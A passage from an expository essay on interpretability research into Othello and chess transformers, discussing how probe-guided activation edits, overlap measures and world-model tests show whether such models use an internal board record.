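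When Baldwin tried to change a player's favourite corner from top left to bottom left, much of the board record changed immediately. Later layers gradually restored it, and the final predictions looked normal, so the output alone would not have revealed the disturbance.

### Comparing three sets of moves

These cases suggest a general procedure for diagnosing a partial effect:

1. List the legal moves of the intended board B′.
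2. Probe the activations after the edit, and have the simulator list the legal moves of the board the probe reads.
3. List the moves that the edited model predicts.
4. Compare the three sets.

Balogh and Jelasity used a suitable measure of agreement in their study of chess models. They compare the true board, the board a probe reads and the model's predictions, all without edits. A move counts as predicted if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%. The overlap between any two sets X and Y, known as intersection over union, is the number of moves in both divided by the number in either:

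overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no moves in common. Unlike the top-N error, it doesn't force the model to predict a fixed number of moves. For an edit, the intended board takes the place of the true one. These invented results for the position after C5 show how the three overlaps separate different failures:

| Result of the edit | Intended and probed | Intended and predicted | Probed and predicted |
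|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads B′, model predicts all five moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe reads D5 as empty, model predicts C4 and E6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Probe reads D4 as white too, model predicts that board's moves | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Probe reads B′, model still predicts C4, C6 and E6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probe reads B′, model adds the new moves but keeps C6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Probe reads the old board, model predicts all five moves | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

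In the second and third rows, the edit writes the wrong board and the model's predictions match that board. Baldwin's A1 edit looks like this kind of failure. In the fourth and fifth rows, the probe reads the right board, but the model's predictions don't fully match it. The last row would mean the probe missed a change that affected the model's predictions.

The 1% threshold doesn't show how probable the new moves are, so researchers should report the probabilities too. Like the top-N error, the measure suits models trained on random games much better than models of human play.

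### What the comparison found in chess models

Balogh and Jelasity measured the three overlaps on 15,000 test games. The probed board's legal moves and the model's predictions differed clearly in how well they agreed with the true board. The difference was largest in models that learned to predict moves and report the board at the same time. Their probes agreed with the true board almost perfectly, but their predictions matched it much less well.

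Some of this difference is expected in models trained on human games, because they leave out legal moves that people rarely play. Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to spread probability over all legal moves, which brought their predictions closer to the true set. Low overlap can therefore come from what the model learned to predict, even if it uses an accurate board.

Their analysis of illegal moves avoids that problem. They took the games in which an opponent tried to make the probe misread the board and succeeded in lowering its accuracy. When the model played an illegal move in these games, they checked whether the move was legal on the board that the probe read. If a misread board had caused the illegal move, the move should often be legal on that board.

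For the standard next-move models trained on the largest sets of human and random games, this was true of only 19% and 14% of the illegal moves. (One sentence in the paper describes these shares the opposite way, but the argument only makes sense if they are read as they are here.) Among the eight models trained on the smallest datasets, the shares ranged from 26% to 58%. Balogh and Jelasity count this as further evidence that the probed boards have no causal role in most of the models.

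The low shares show that most of these errors didn't come from the probe's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the models ignore the board. A model could represent the board correctly and still misapply a rule, for example by moving a pinned piece, and that move would also be illegal on the probed board. In Balogh and Jelasity's classification of errors, only attempts to move a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, clearly indicate a wrong board. Other errors could come from mistakes about the board, the rules or earlier moves.

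The probes read only the last layer, so editing the middle layers and then running a three-set comparison would test the causal claim more directly.

### When the probe misreads the edit

The procedure depends on the probe, which was trained on ordinary activations. An edit can produce activations unlike any of those, and the probe may then decode a board that the model isn't using. More broadly, Balogh and Jelasity point out that probes are trained to recover the true board, so a probe may find it even where the model's predictions depend on something else. They suggest developing probes that show what the model itself represents, but leave this to future work.

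Using the same probe to make an edit and to check it is circular. If researchers adjust the activations until the probe reads B′, a later B′ reading from that probe shows only that the adjustment worked. A separately trained probe or a reading from a later, unedited layer is a better check. Baldwin found that a probe trained on layer 6 reads the earlier layers about as well as their own probes do, but is less accurate on layers 7 and 8. So a probe trained on another layer may fail in the layers where the model makes its final predictions.

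Even an accurate probe makes enough mistakes to affect the measured overlaps. Balogh and Jelasity's probe for the standard model trained on 16 million human games is 97.0% accurate, or about two wrong squares per board. Its accuracy on squares with pieces is only 91.8%, because it is biased towards calling squares empty. One missing piece can open a line and add several moves to the probed set. Researchers therefore need to measure the same overlaps on unedited positions first, to see how much disagreement the probe causes without an edit.

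A simulator also needs a definite board, while a probe gives probabilities. If the probe assigns a 55% probability to D5 being white after a weak edit, the simulator treats the square as white and lists all five moves. The model might give the new moves only a little probability, and the comparison would suggest that it does not use its record of the board. The blurred pawns in Karvonen's chess model could cause the same confusion on several squares. Reporting the probe's probabilities next to the overlaps would make such cases visible.

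Researchers could instead leave out the probe and search for the board that best fits the predictions, but different boards can have the same legal moves. If a model predicts only C4 and E6 after C5, it might have recorded D5 as empty, or it might have left D5 black and recorded a white disc on C6. Each of these boards differs from the true one by a single square, and researchers can't tell from the next-move predictions alone which one the model recorded.

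## What full, partial and failed edits are evidence for

### What a full match supports

If an edited model's predictions match the simulator's whole list, the model probably computes its moves from the edited record. This holds only if the researchers didn't use the list to make the edit. Someone who tries hundreds of edit strengths in each position and keeps the best one has partly fitted the edit to the list. Edits made with Nanda and colleagues' vectors are better evidence, because the vectors come from probes trained only to predict what each square contains.

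In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues set out what it means for a network to contain a world model. The main condition is

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, α turns it into the network's input, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is a simple function such as a linear probe, and φ₁ is a simple description of the world. In Othello, this means that probing the early layers gives the same board as looking at the discs. A network can meet this condition in uninteresting ways, so the paper adds several narrower terms:

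| Term | Condition | Othello-GPT's board record |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the description straight from the input | Yes for colours, no for empty squares |
| Emergent | No simple function gets it from the output | Yes, since different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | It determines some aspect of the output | Edits test this |
| Causally complete | It determines the whole output | Perhaps nearly, in the model trained on random games |
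| Local | The conditions hold only for some inputs | Possible, if some late-game moves rely on shortcuts |

Empty squares don't count as learned because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its word is missing from the list of moves, which the network hardly has to compute. Nanda and colleagues found that the probe's "empty" direction for each square points nearly opposite to what the first layer's attention heads output when somebody plays there (average cosine −0.862). Colours depend on how the moves interact, so no linear function of the moves gives them exactly. Flipping a disc is therefore a better test of a learned record than erasing one.

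### Could the edit push the moves directly?

The main objection to treating a successful edit as evidence that the model uses its internal board is that the edit may change the predicted moves without changing that board. Anything added to the residual stream also reaches the final classifier, so the vector for "D5 is mine" might directly raise the scores of moves that are often legal when D5 is mine. Training the probe only on board labels doesn't rule this out, because some moves are legal more often when D5 has a certain colour, and the probe may have picked up that correlation.

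However, a direct push would favour almost the same moves in every position, while the correct consequences depend on the other discs. Suppose white answers C5 with C6, which turns D5 white again. It is now black's turn, so D5 is "yours", just as it was after C5. The same vector should make it "mine" in both positions:

| Position | Change to D5 | Moves to remove | Moves to add |
|---|---|---|---|
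| After C5, white to move | black to white | C6 | B5, D3, F5 |
| After C5 C6, black to move | white to black | D6 | B7, F3 |

The two rows have no moves in common, so a push that worked after C5 would promote three illegal moves after C6. One fixed push per square therefore can't explain an average error of 0.10 over 1,000 different cases. The argument applies less directly to gradient descent, which finds a new change for each position. However, that change is optimized only for the probe's reading of the board.

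An edit that pushes directly on the model's output should work in the last layer, but single-layer edits there had almost no effect in either Othello or chess.

Nanda and colleagues edit every layer, so some of their effect could still be direct. Researchers could measure that part by subtracting all the added vectors again just before the final classifier:

x(final, corrected) = x(final) − (sum of the vectors added at each layer)

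If the predictions still match B′, later layers must have computed the change.

Consequences that have to change together are also hard to explain as a direct push on the model's outputs. In TaxiGPT, the correct turn depends on both the edited position and the unedited destination. Deleting a chess piece is a weaker test because simply making that piece's moves less likely would achieve most of the score. The moves that the deletion makes legal are better evidence.

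None of this shows that the edit acts on a complete board. It might act on something between the board and the moves, such as a set of detectors for particular lines of discs.

### Why a failed edit proves less

A successful edit is stronger evidence that a model uses a board record than a failed edit is that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit works on 60% of models that use a board record and on 2% of models that don't. A success then makes the odds that a model uses one 30 times as high (0.60/0.02), while a failure divides those odds by only 2.45 (0.98/0.40).

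Edits often fail even in models that use a record, because researchers may edit the wrong variable. In Othello-GPT, the linear directions for "black" and "white" mostly cancel out over a game, so edits along them could have failed even though the model tracks every disc. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and give the example of a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who assumes that the neuron holds the distance itself will get erratic results from editing it. Adding 3 to its value changes a distance of 1 to 2, but a distance of 7 only to about 7.2, even though the neuron records the distance exactly.

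An edit can also leave another copy of the true state in place. Li and colleagues use this to explain why editing a single layer of Othello-GPT gives weaker results. Under their definition, a complete edit at one layer would change the activations at every position in the sequence. The Othello edits change only the latest position, so later layers can still get the true state from earlier positions.

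Editing the latest position at many layers leaves the earlier positions unchanged. Li and colleagues treat it as a series of partial edits at different layers, each of which contains a version of the board. They suggest that a future method might get a strong effect by editing every position at just one layer. That method would need a target for each earlier position, but a board that no game can reach has no history to provide those targets.

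Finally, an edit can produce activations that never occur in the network's normal use. When Karvonen edited either of the first two layers alone, the chess model played far worse than with no edit. This is better evidence that the edits damaged the model's processing than that the model has no record of the board.

A failed edit is stronger evidence if the same method works on a similar model. For example, Brodjian and colleagues' edits worked in ordinary Othello but did much worse in the simpler variants. Trying several edit strengths and layers would also help, as would using a separate probe to show that the edited board persisted into later layers while the predictions stayed the same.

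### Three explanations of a partial effect

If their equations hold only approximately, Li and colleagues count this as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour. The rest may come from heuristics (simple rules that are often right), and they cite Othello-GPT as a likely case.

A partial effect could therefore mean that the model uses one board record and the edit wrote it imperfectly. It could mean that some computations use the record while others take shortcuts. Or the model may have many local rules and no shared record at all. All three can produce the same average score. Suppose an edit should add three moves, as it does after C5, and that over many positions each move appears 70% of the time on average:

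| Explanation | All three appear | One or two appear | None appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record, which the edit writes correctly 70% of the time | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| A record for two moves, and a shortcut that blocks the third 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| A separate rule for each move, each following the edit 70% of the time | 34% | 63% | 3% |

If the model keeps a single record of the board, its errors after an edit should be consistent with one another. When the edit writes the wrong board, the predictions should still fit that board, including for moves that nobody meant to change.

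Shortcuts should cause errors in recognisable places, such as late in the game or in familiar openings. After an edit, the model should still predict the old state's consequences wherever a shortcut uses information that the edit didn't change, and it should stop doing so when researchers edit that information too. The variable-tracking model's shortcut of copying the number on the first line would produce such errors.

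If the model uses separate local rules, edits should fail for each rule independently, and often no single board will fit all the predictions. Different rules might also start to respond at different edit strengths.

Real results won't be this clear. If an edit is too weak, separate rules could all fail, so researchers should compare the pattern at several edit strengths. They would also need results for individual moves, but the published Othello studies mostly report averages.

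An average error of 0.10 means that at most 5% of Nanda and colleagues' cases contain a wrong move. If independent rules had to add three moves and get all three right in 95% of cases, each rule would have to follow the edit more than 98% of the time. Such reliability is easier to explain if the rules read the same record.

### A bag of heuristics

The most detailed case for local rules is *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report whose authors include Karvonen. It accepts that probes can read the board and that edits change the moves, and it examines how the network computes the board from the transcript and the moves from the board.

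One rule for updating the board applies when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The first two layers shift the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the ones next to it. If B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, the shift is wrong, and later layers correct it. The probe's readings often move back and forth between layers in this way, as one would expect if the network summed the outputs of many unreliable rules.

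Local rules also seem to produce the moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that almost perfectly meet the test of becoming active only when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board (an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 boards). In three of the later layers, neurons that meet this threshold and each support a single move cover 75.2% of all patterns.

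Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, doing so raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Neurons there seem to lower the probabilities of legal moves, perhaps to keep them equal. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game.

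The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, though they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. The successful edits are compatible with this, since one set of heuristics may write the board to a shared record that another set reads. A neuron that supports F5 because D5 is "mine" and E5 is "yours" would respond to a new value for D5, and so would the neurons for B5 and D3. The edits are evidence against rules that compute moves directly from the transcript, but they provide little evidence about whether the rules that write or read the board are compact.

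About a quarter of the patterns have no pattern neuron that passes the strict criteria. A test could check whether the errors left after an edit fall mostly on moves that depend on those patterns. If they do, that would suggest an edit's reliability depends on individual rules.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The record also might not contain the whole board. A model trained to predict legal moves could encode only the information needed to find them, and represent two boards the same way whenever they allow the same moves. The Othello edits can't detect this because their score depends only on the legal moves of B′, which makes it the same for every board with those moves.

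*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* uses a simplified version of Connect Four to illustrate the problem. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that gives all seven columns equal probability, whatever the board, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different boards may allow the same moves for a long time before a column fills up in one of them.

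The paper builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about simple rule-based systems. If two states of such a system are truly different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that sequence may be long. The paper proves that a model that predicted exactly the legal moves after every possible game would also get all longer sequences right. A good score on one move after an edit does not guarantee correct predictions for longer sequences.

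The position after C5 E6 gives a small example. Black's legal moves are F3, F4, F5, F6 and F7. Erasing the disc on C5 doesn't change them, so an ordinary editing test would have to leave this case out. After black plays F4, white can play B5 if C5 still holds its disc, but if C5 is empty, white can play C5 itself and B5 is illegal.

The paper turns this idea into two tests that don't use edits. One takes two games that reach the same board and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The other takes games that reach different boards and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal on only one of them. TaxiGPT scored 100% on the same-state test with single moves and 50% with longer routes.

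The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on the same-board test, and 0.99 (precision) and 1.00 (recall) on the different-board test. The championship version scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. The 0.00 is partly due to the test's strictness. A pair of games fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a move that the model gives less than 1% probability after the other game, and a model of human play may give many legal moves less than that.

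The high scores for the random-game version are good evidence that its predictions are consistent over whole games, but weaker evidence about merging. The researchers drew the different boards at random from games of equal length, and most such pairs probably differ in their legal moves straight away. A transformer also has access to the whole transcript after every move, so it could wait to compute a disc's colour until it matters, without making any mistakes.

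Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for merging more directly. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, and recorded the labels it gave other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalises by board should give matching labels to games that reach the same board, and unrelated labels to games that reach different boards.

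The score for different boards runs from 0 (no better than a model that ignores its input) to 1 (perfect separation). The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they didn't. The other four types of network, including recurrent ones, also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the full board, and the wrong boards these models produced often had exactly the right legal moves. The researchers suggest that the models recover "enough of" the board to find the next moves.

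Other explanations are possible. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, so a model that generalised from the full board might label them alike too. A fairer comparison would match pairs by the number of squares on which they differ. One wrong square often leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a fair test would also compare the wrong boards with boards that have the same number of random errors. The labelling test covers only the first ten moves of a game, and it measures what a network learns easily from a few examples, which may differ from what it uses to predict moves.

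Some consequences depend on the full board even when the legal moves don't. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Nobody seems to have combined such tasks with edits, but the experiment would be simple. Suppose black leads by 13 discs to 12, and researchers edit the model's record to turn one black disc white, choosing a disc whose colour affects no legal move. White now leads 13 to 12 in the record, so a model that uses it should change its answer about which colour has more discs. Researchers can check that answer at the edited position, so the edit doesn't need to last into the next move.

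### The best reply for a world model

Someone can accept nearly all the evidence that Othello-GPT uses heuristics and still hold that it has a world model. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, they could look like a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description generates all the rules. If it does, they may be one algorithm in parallel form.

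Some of the rules seem to fit a common template. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, defines a family of rules by a square, a direction and a number of discs to turn over. This makes "independent heuristics" a less obvious description, although a researcher's compact definition doesn't show that training found the rules in a compact way.

Another comment is that Othello-GPT's architecture limits how it can compute a board. It can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board exists only in layers that come too late to be useful, so it has to combine partly finished information within eight layers. A large set of rules that are usually right, with later ones correcting earlier ones, may be close to the best solution available.

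Vafa and colleagues' own results count against the merging argument. A transformer pretrained on moves named the colour with more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 96.5% for the balance between top and bottom, and from 96.7% to 99.6% for the edges. A record of only the legal moves would be little help in counting discs, so these results suggest that pretraining preserves much more than the list of legal moves. They don't show that the model uses every disc when it predicts a move.

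Defenders sometimes also cite broader probing results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99% and very similar features. This makes it less likely that the board record is a quirk of one network, but it is probing evidence and can't replace edits.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on philosophers who require a representation to cause the relevant behaviour and to help explain why the model succeeds at its task. A model can meet this standard for some tasks and rely on heuristics for others, so Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism produces the behaviour in each case. By this standard, the edits are strong evidence that the random-game version of Othello-GPT represents the discs that affect its next move. The evidence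 is weaker for discs that affect only later moves, because the published edits barely test them.
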